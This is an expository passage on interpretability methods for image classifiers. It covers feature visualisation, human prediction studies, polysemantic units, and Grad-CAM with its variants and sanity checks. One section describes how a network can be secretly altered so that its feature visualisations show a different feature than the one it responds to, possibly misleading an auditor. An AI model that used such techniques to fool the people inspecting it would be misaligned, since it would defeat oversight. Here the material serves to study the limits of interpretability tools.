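The 2017 settings suited GoogLeNet, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the method fails on modern networks, however many transformations are added. To find out why, they synthesised pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer and compared them with real photographs. The synthesised pictures had much more of their energy in fine patterns than the photographs did. Older networks such as VGG had not shown this excess, and the team suspects that slowing the growth of fine patterns is no longer enough when a network is very deep.

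Their alternative, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_z\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big]$$

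The inverse Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, turns the waves back into an image. Since the search can't raise any magnitude, it can't give the image more fine detail than an average photograph has. The search needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise, and takes 256 steps.

Fel and colleagues also gave the pictures to six other networks. For pictures made from a ResNet, VGG16 assigned the intended class 90% of the time with MACO and 20% with the 2017 method. This is good evidence that MACO's pictures are recognisable, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because other networks would probably misclassify a picture that correctly showed a quirk of one network. When the team removed the cropping and the noise, the pictures' class score rose from about 5 to 11.7 but they looked less like photographs, so the most realistic picture is not the one that activates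 the unit most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may need to look unnatural to show that a unit detects a spurious feature.

### What the picture leaves out

A synthesised image describes the network in general, so checking whether the unit fired on the tiger cat still requires looking at the feature map for that photograph.

Neither picture shows whether the unit affected the decision. Finding out requires either a measure of influence, such as the activation multiplied by its gradient, or an intervention that switches the unit off. A later section describes interfaces that display such measures next to the pictures.

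The picture also mainly shows what activates the unit most strongly. Another feature might bring the unit to 70% of its maximum on many ordinary photographs and never appear in a synthesised image. Morcos and colleagues also found some evidence that the units people understand most easily matter less to the network than others do, which is a reason for caution about any collection of attractive examples.

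### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict the unit's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet with ten people in one experiment and 23 in another. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. They had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

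With synthesised reference images, participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With photographs from the dataset, which the researchers included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster on average. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. In the second experiment, people with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay participants. Even when participants saw only one reference image, they did better with a photograph than with a synthesised picture (73% correct against 65%).

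Accuracy in the experiment was only slightly higher for hand-picked units than for random ones, and the difference was not significant. This gives little support to the suspicion that published feature visualisations, which are often hand-picked, look better than those of typical units.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should tell people how units behave on natural images. That is fair if the goal is to predict the network's behaviour, but it doesn't address Olah and colleagues' main argument, that synthesis isolates causes. A person could match photographs of dogs to other photographs of dogs without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes or the fur.

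Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues addressed this gap in a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One square lay where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to eyes would choose the copy with the eyes visible.

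The team recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took part as experts. Each online participant saw either no reference pictures or one of four kinds: synthesised images, dataset examples, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Accuracy was 67% with synthesised images and 66 to 67% with the other three kinds. Participants without reference pictures still reached 60%, because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. The experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

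Simple rules came close to these results. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose covered area had the least contrast. Accuracy with synthesised images was about seven points higher than with unaided guessing and four points higher than with a rule that ignores the unit. The square had a fixed size and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have limited accuracy in every condition but doesn't explain why the supposedly causal synthesised images had no advantage over photographs.

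Fel and colleagues used almost the same task to test MACO, with 174 participants and class units from VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO pictures predicted better than people who saw pictures made with the 2017 method. The 2017-method group did not differ significantly from people who saw no pictures. None of the groups saw dataset examples, so it remains unclear whether MACO pictures are better than photographs.

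The largest study in this series, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), suggests that the earlier figures were also too favourable. It used the same task of choosing between two photographs and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although some were far larger or had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Dataset examples were more helpful than synthesised images for every network. Synthesised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attack were much more helpful than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, but still much less helpful than photographs.

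For two of the networks, the team then made the choice slightly harder by using photographs at the 99th percentile of the unit's activation instead of the most extreme ones in ImageNet. These photographs still activate the unit more than almost all others do. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthesised reference images and also dropped sharply with dataset examples. People can therefore learn something about a unit's strongest responses from these pictures, but not much about its responses in general.

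### Do synthesised images show how the network handles photographs?

A deeper objection is that a network may process synthesised images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that one can build such a network on purpose. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. A small classifier, $E$, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. With a large constant $k$, the new unit behaves like this:

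$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$ makes the first term zero, so $A = F$. During feature visualisation, $E = 0$ makes the second term zero, so $A = D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in real photographs, but its synthesised picture shows a doughnut. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time. Its task is easy because an image that starts as noise looks unlike a photograph at every stage of the search. When the researchers scrambled the pictures for the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

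Their other method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so an added unit can stay inactive at the levels photographs reach and control the picture above them. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to mislead an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues consider this rarely plausible. They present the circuits mainly as proof that the pictures can fail to reflect the network's behaviour.

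To find out whether this happens in ordinary networks, they studied the class units of an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a synthesised "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured the correlation between the two patterns of activation in each layer, scaled so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

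A synthesised image has unusual colours and no ordinary background, so some difference is to be expected. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the earliest layers, but argue that the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as detecting parts of objects, should respond alike. Their argument is strong for the class units and the 2017 method they tested, but it applies less directly to a unit in the middle of the network, because its picture passes through fewer layers.

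They also proved a limit on what the method can guarantee. Feature visualisation at best finds the images with the highest and lowest activation, and many different functions share the same extremes. For example, if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the two-pixel score from the first section, $S = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, is highest when both pixels are white, at 11.05, and lowest when both are black, at 0. Swapping the weights gives $S' = 10\,x_1 + 1.05\,x_2$, which has the same extremes at the same images. But for an image with only the first pixel white, $S$ is 1.05 and $S'$ is 10. Someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell whether that image's score was high or low.

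The theorem covers much more complicated functions, including trained neural networks. A person who always guesses the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activation will never be off by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues show that no way of interpreting the two extreme images guarantees a smaller error, unless one already knows a good deal about the function.

This result concerns the worst case and does not show how well the pictures work for the networks people actually train. Borowski's participants did learn something from the pictures, but their accuracy fell sharply on slightly less extreme photographs, as one would expect if a unit's extreme responses reveal little about the rest of its range.

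Fel and colleagues respond to the earlier criticism from the human experiments. They attribute the poor results to unrealistic pictures and the habit of using them alone, and propose making the pictures more realistic and combining them with other methods. Olah and colleagues had already written in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a complete understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues agree that the pictures are useful for exploration, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend always adding dataset examples, but warn that a manipulated network can make those misleading too.

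### Units that respond to several things

Dataset examples also guard against a simpler error. Each run of gradient ascent usually yields one picture, and a unit may respond to more than that picture shows. For unit 143 in GoogLeNet's block mixed4a, the picture contained two eyes above which the edges curved downwards, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them:

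$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}, \qquad (G_a)_{ij} = \sum_{p} A^{(a)}_{p,i}\,A^{(a)}_{p,j}$$

The table $G_a$ records how strongly each pair of channels, $i$ and $j$, fires together in image $a$, regardless of position. The term $C$ is higher when these tables differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. However, the added term can introduce unrelated details just to make the images different.

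Other units respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and Olah and colleagues concluded that single units may not be the right way to divide up a network. They also found that random combinations of units often had a recognisable meaning, though less often than single units did.

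The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network with too few units stores unrelated features in the same unit because they rarely interfere. Many researchers therefore stopped studying units directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this explanation for GoogLeNet. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and took part in the early studies of the network, argues that its architecture overloads the late layers and that weak tools made them look worse. In the paper, ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, raised the share of last-layer units that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99 to 100%.

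This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment, in which newer architectures were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, but the two results measure different things. The experiment averaged over units from many layers and tested whether lay people could predict responses from a few images, while Cammarata's figure concerns the last layer. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and testing the improved network with the same prediction task would help to resolve the discrepancy.

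Most of the other new evidence concerns language models, so it bears on GoogLeNet only indirectly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with single neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, also call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons are needed, per word or word fragment, to keep each model's predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold, so there may still be too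 many to read even if each one is readable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

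## Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM: separating the cat from the dog

Pictures of individual channels don't show how much each channel matters to a class. A class activation map is a coarse heatmap made by weighting each channel's feature map by the channel's importance for one class and adding up the results.

### The class activation map

The original method, CAM, does not work on networks that end in several fully connected layers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, 2015) replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, and a single layer that turns the averages into class scores.

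Let $A_{ij}^k$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, let $Z$ be the number of positions, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the score is:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right)$$

This adds up positions first and channels second. Swapping the two sums leaves the total unchanged:

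$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Apart from the factor $1/Z$, each cell is exactly what that position contributes to the score. A made-up network with two channels and two positions shows how the map separates classes:

| | Cat's head | Dog's head | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for pointed ears | 6 | 0 | 3 |
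| Channel for floppy ears | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Map for "tiger cat" (weights 2 and −1) | 12 | −8 | 2 |
| Map for "boxer" (weights −1 and 2) | −6 | 16 | 5 |

The averages in the last two rows are the class scores, so this network would predict "boxer". Both maps use the same activations and differ only in the weights. In a real example from Zhou and colleagues, the "dome" map for a photograph of a domed building covered the rounded upper part, and the "palace" map covered the flat lower part.

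The team also used the maps to locate objects. They kept the area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece, without the colour segmentation that the 2013 saliency experiment needed. With five guesses per image, a modified GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 43.00% on the ImageNet validation images, compared with 50.55% for boxes from saliency maps of the original GoogLeNet.

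The disadvantage is that most networks have to be altered and retrained. This usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points, but AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, lost more. Its error on the first guess rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The map also explains the altered network, which may not make decisions the same way as the original.

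### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for retraining by using gradients in place of the learned weights $w_k^c$. To explain "tiger cat", Grad-CAM takes these steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the "tiger cat" score, before the softmax, with respect to every activation in those maps.
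3. Average the gradient over each map, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 (without the enlargement) are:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

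On a network that ends in global average pooling and one further layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, except that it removes the negative values. Raising a single activation by one unit raises its channel's average by $1/Z$, which changes the score by $w_k^c/Z$. The gradient is the same at every position, so its average is $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant $1/Z$.

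VGG-16, the network in most of Selvaraju and colleagues' experiments, has three fully connected layers after its convolutional layers. Because of these layers, the gradient can vary across positions within a channel, so a single weight per channel is an approximation and the cells of the map no longer add up to the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other classes. In the made-up example, the −8 over the dog's head would become zero in the map for "tiger cat". When they kept the negative values, the localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But without negative values, the map can't show that the dog's head counts against "tiger cat". Reversing the sign of the gradient gives a second map that marks the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in "tiger cat".

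The last step, enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image, assumes that a position in a late layer corresponds to the same position in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this "a huge leap of trust". VGG-16's final feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and the smooth edges of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from interpolation between cells. The assumption is reasonable because convolution preserves the layout of the image, but each cell also depends on pixels well outside its square.

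Earlier layers have finer grids, but when Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to progressively earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps located the cat less and less well. This is probably because the detectors there respond to simpler patterns.

### Guided Grad-CAM

In the photograph of the cat and the dog, Grad-CAM marks the cat but is too coarse to show which features led the network to label it a "tiger cat". Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through active units, shows the stripes, but its pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical.

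Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat", pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel on the cat's stripes has a value of 0.8 in the first map and 0.9 in the second. The product is 0.72. A pixel on the dog's muzzle might have 0.9 in the first map but only 0.05 in the second, which gives 0.045. The dog almost disappears, and the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain.

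Guided Grad-CAM was an early combination of two explanation methods, in which Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation fills in the detail. Because it multiplies the two maps, it can't show anything that either one misses. The multiplication also doesn't make the details specific to the class. Inside the cat's region, the image still shows the edges guided backpropagation found, whether or not they distinguish a tiger cat from a Persian cat.

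### Experiments on location, people and occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested how well the maps locate objects. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had a localisation error of 56.51%. The error was 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for saliency maps; the saliency figure comes from Zhou and colleagues' earlier experiment.

These errors include the 30.38% of images for which VGG-16's top prediction was wrong. Among the correctly classified images, the box was wrong roughly 38% of the time with Grad-CAM and 44% with saliency maps. The same calculation for CAM gives about 36%, so its boxes were slightly better than Grad-CAM's, and its total error was higher because the altered network classified images less accurately. The main advantage of Grad-CAM over CAM is therefore that it doesn't require changing the network.

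A second experiment tested whether people could tell which class a visualisation was meant to explain. The researchers chose photographs containing objects from exactly two categories, made a visualisation for each category separately, and asked 43 online workers which of the two each visualisation depicted. The workers answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Random guessing would be right half the time, so guided backpropagation gave no useful information about the class, while Guided Grad-CAM gave some.

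The experiment shows that the combination is more class-discriminative than guided backpropagation. It doesn't show that the combination is better than Grad-CAM alone, because the workers never saw a plain Grad-CAM map. The plain map might have done as well, since all the class information comes from Grad-CAM.

In a third experiment, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could identify the better network from either kind of picture, and Guided Grad-CAM helped a little more. This could be because its pictures looked more plausible for VGG-16.

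The test of faithfulness compared each method's maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs, using rank correlation. This is 1 if two maps put all regions in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, so the combination was barely better than Grad-CAM alone. Occlusion maps are an imperfect reference, but correlations this low are still weak support for calling Grad-CAM faithful.

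Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to investigate hidden bias in a network. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender as a shortcut. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

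The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set, and in the published examples its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The first network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, which also fits the explanation. The maps were useful because the researchers could form a hypothesis from them and test it by changing the data. Counting the men and women in the training images would have raised the same suspicion, but someone would first have had to think of gender as a possible problem.

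### The dog in the "airliner" image

Selvaraju and colleagues also added adversarial noise, too faint for a person to see, to the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat. VGG-16 then assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, while the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$. Yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" each still marked the correct animal. The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

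Grad-CAM's map can reasonably stay the same when the decision changes completely, partly because it explains a class score and not a probability. Under the softmax, a "boxer" probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ means that the score for "airliner" exceeds the score for "boxer" by about 46. The "boxer" score may have hardly changed. If the late layers still detected a dog and the evidence for "airliner" merely outweighed it, a map of the dog would faithfully explain the "boxer" score.

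Even with such a map, explaining the decision would require the map for "airliner", and the researchers presented only the maps for the two animals. Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence is, because a map whose highest value is 0.01 looks as bright on screen as one whose highest value is 100.

The other possibility is that the map depends more on what the convolutional layers detect than on how the classifier uses it. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) shows how this can make maps stable. The method displays the main pattern shared by the feature maps and uses no class information. Under adversarial noise, its maps stayed almost identical while Grad-CAM maps changed. The paper presents this as an advantage, but a method that ignores the classifier can't reveal a change in the classifier's behaviour.

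Grad-CAM is less detached than that. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) attacked five networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50, and found that the highlighted region shifted consistently in all of them. The "airliner" picture is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM is robust in general. Its map could be a faithful map of a losing class, or it could follow any dog the network detects. The next section describes tests that randomise a network's weights, which examine more directly how much a map depends on what the network learned.

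### The objection to averaging gradients

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the third step of Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient over each feature map. A later layer may use the same channel differently in different places, and averaging removes those differences.

Suppose a channel for fur has an activation of 4 over the cat and 4 over the dog. The next layer computes the score for "tiger cat" with a weight of 3 at the cat's position and −1 at the dog's. The fur on the cat then adds 12 to the score, and the fur on the dog subtracts 4. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get 1 and multiplies both activations by it:

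| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 12 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM, with the average gradient of 1 | 4 | 4 |
| HiResCAM, before removing negatives | 12 | −4 |

Grad-CAM marks the dog as strongly as the cat, although the dog lowered the score. HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

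$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The formula is the gradient-times-input calculation from the saliency section, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows those maps, the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant that does not depend on the image, and the gradient is the weights. Each HiResCAM cell is then exactly that position's contribution to the score.

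The guarantee does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, for which neither method is exact. For networks that end in global average pooling, including standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the most common use of Grad-CAM on these networks.

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They measured the distance between each method's map and the true contributions. It was zero for HiResCAM, as expected from the proof, and above zero for Grad-CAM in all 20 object categories.

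Their other results show how misleading common tests can be. On the ResNet version, HiResCAM was exact, but two tests favoured the less faithful Grad-CAM maps. The Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with the outlines of the objects (31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM). In 3,750 judgements, online workers also mostly found them larger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For sofas, workers judged Grad-CAM the more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

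Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object should never be used to test an explanation, because the network may have used the background. That possibility also weakens the localisation results of Zhou and of Selvaraju and colleagues as evidence of faithfulness. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM wrongly suggested that a network had predicted lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

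### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Researchers have proposed many replacements for Grad-CAM's weights. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on class activation maps and related methods. Four of the variants appear often in comparisons:

- Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive gradients and gives some positions more weight than others in the average, with the aim of covering several instances of the same object.
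- Score-CAM, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, uses no gradients and instead masks the photograph with each enlarged feature map, taking the resulting class score as that map's weight.
- Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero in turn and uses the relative fall in the class score as its weight.
- LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient wherever that gradient is positive, which also makes the finer maps of earlier layers usable.

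Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM run the network once for each channel, so they are much slower than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ may differ less from Grad-CAM than its formula suggests. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that leaving negative gradients out of Grad-CAM's average has the same effect.

Of these four, only LayerCAM lets the weight vary across a feature map. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested what happens when the weight is constant across the map. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet with some of its weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The network still ranked the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

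They then made 200 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. A faithful map should be empty in the strip. The researchers measured the strength of the map there relative to the whole map, using the square root of the summed squares. On this scale a uniformly bright map would score about 49%. For the 100 pictures assembled from real photographs, the averages were:

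| Method | Strength in the blind strip |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% |

Computing the weights without gradients made little difference, so the main problem is applying one weight to a whole map. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the classifier, did about as badly as a uniform map.

HiResCAM had the opposite problem, leaving 61% of the image blank although only 24% had no effect on the network's output. The researchers had cut off the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in the last feature maps, but cells in the remaining five rows still received information from pixels further down the image. Enlarging the map to the size of the image doesn't account for this, so a map that is exact for the last layer can still be wrong about the pixels.

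As a compromise, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) replaces the average gradient with a simplified gradient that keeps the main spatial patterns. The paper proves that this is the closest approximation of its kind, but found a case in which a closer approximation did not improve localisation. It also reports that the ranking of methods by overlap with objects depends on how bright a cell must be to count, and that for small objects the ranking reversed at some thresholds.

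Deletion tests evaluate a map without using object outlines. They remove pixels in the order the map ranks them, and a lower score means the network's confidence fell faster. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied this test to a network that recognises hand signs. Grad-CAM scored 0.081, Grad-CAM++ 0.110 and random removal 0.211. The Grad-CAM++ maps looked sharper but left out context that the network used.

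The result was very different for industrial inspection. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), where lower scores are better, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on a ResNet, against 0.498 for random removal. On a DenseNet it scored 0.544, slightly worse than random removal at 0.508. The heatmaps still looked smooth and plausible. Grad-CAM normally equals CAM on these networks and divides the score exactly, so the averaging objection probably doesn't explain the failure. Possible causes are the coarse grid, if the defects are small, and the network's reaction to the blanked pixels.

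The faithfulness of Grad-CAM's explanations also depends on the network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 90 versions of three networks at different levels of accuracy. On two deletion measures, explanations were more faithful for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, than for VGG-16. This is consistent with Grad-CAM being less accurate for networks with several fully connected layers, though the networks also differ in other ways. Selvaraju and colleagues' results on VGG-16 may not carry over to other networks.

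### Two classes on one object

The boxer and the tiger cat are an easy case for a class activation map because the evidence for the two classes lies in different places. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested a harder one using ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they made a map for each of the network's top two predicted labels and measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. They counted a method as class-sensitive if the typical overlap was significantly below 50%.

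Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19 the statistical test gave a p-value of 1, which suggests the typical overlap was well above half. Ablation-CAM passed and failed on the same networks as Grad-CAM. Score-CAM failed only on VGG-19, and Grad-CAM++ only on ResNet-50. The researchers describe many of the maps as nearly identical.

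Even the success on DenseNet-201 depended on the choice of layer. Grad-CAM worked with the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, but failed with the final normalisation layer, where nearly all channels were active. The researchers suggest that sparse activity helps because different classes then use different channels.

This does not contradict Selvaraju and colleagues' result. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a network's top two predictions are often similar classes. If they are "tiger cat" and "Persian cat", the evidence for both should lie on the cat, and two faithful maps would overlap heavily. The coarse grid adds to the overlap, because ResNet-50's last feature maps have only 49 cells and the brightest 5% of pixels cover about two and a half of them. High overlap shows that the maps can't explain why the network scored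 one label above the other, but it doesn't show that either map is wrong about its own class.

Williamson and colleagues propose CASE, a method that addresses the choice between labels. It finds the three classes the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. It then removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction as this average. Its maps passed the overlap test on all four networks.

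The researchers also measured how much the network's confidence fell when they hid the brightest 5% of pixels in each heatmap. On ResNet-50, it fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) caused significantly larger falls than CASE (0.132). Much of the network's confidence may rest on features the classes share, so the pixels that distinguish two classes are not always the ones that support the answer most.

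*Finer-CAM* (2025) compares classes more directly by explaining the difference between their scores, $S_c - S_d$. For Grad-CAM, this means subtracting the weights for class $d$ from those for class $c$. Suppose a channel for fur has a weight of 2.0 for "tiger cat" and 1.9 for "Persian cat", and a channel for stripes has weights of 1.0 and 0.2. An ordinary map for "tiger cat" gives fur twice the weight of stripes. In the difference map, the weights are 0.1 for fur and 0.8 for stripes, so the stripes dominate.

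The paper's example compares two blue birds, the grandala and the blue grosbeak, which have similar bodies and differ mainly in details such as wing colour. The comparison moved the highlighted area to the wings. Eshghi and colleagues point out that the method works best when the reference class resembles the target. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, comparing "tiger cat" with "boxer" would mostly separate the two animals again, and only a comparison with another kind of cat would be likely to single out the stripes.

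## The randomisation test: which maps depend on what the network learned

An explanation of a network's decision should depend on what the network learned in training. Replacing the learned weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, and a map that still looks the same gives no information about those weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea, neither of which requires knowing the correct explanation.

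### The two tests

The first test randomises the network's weights layer by layer, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down until the whole network is random. At each stage, the researchers recompute the map for the same image and compare it with the original map. In a variant, they randomise a single layer and leave the others unchanged.

The second test randomises the training data by shuffling the labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. The researchers train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can do this only by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a network trained on random diagnoses produced the same map for a CT scan as one trained on real diagnoses, the map would explain nothing about how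 scans relate to diagnoses.

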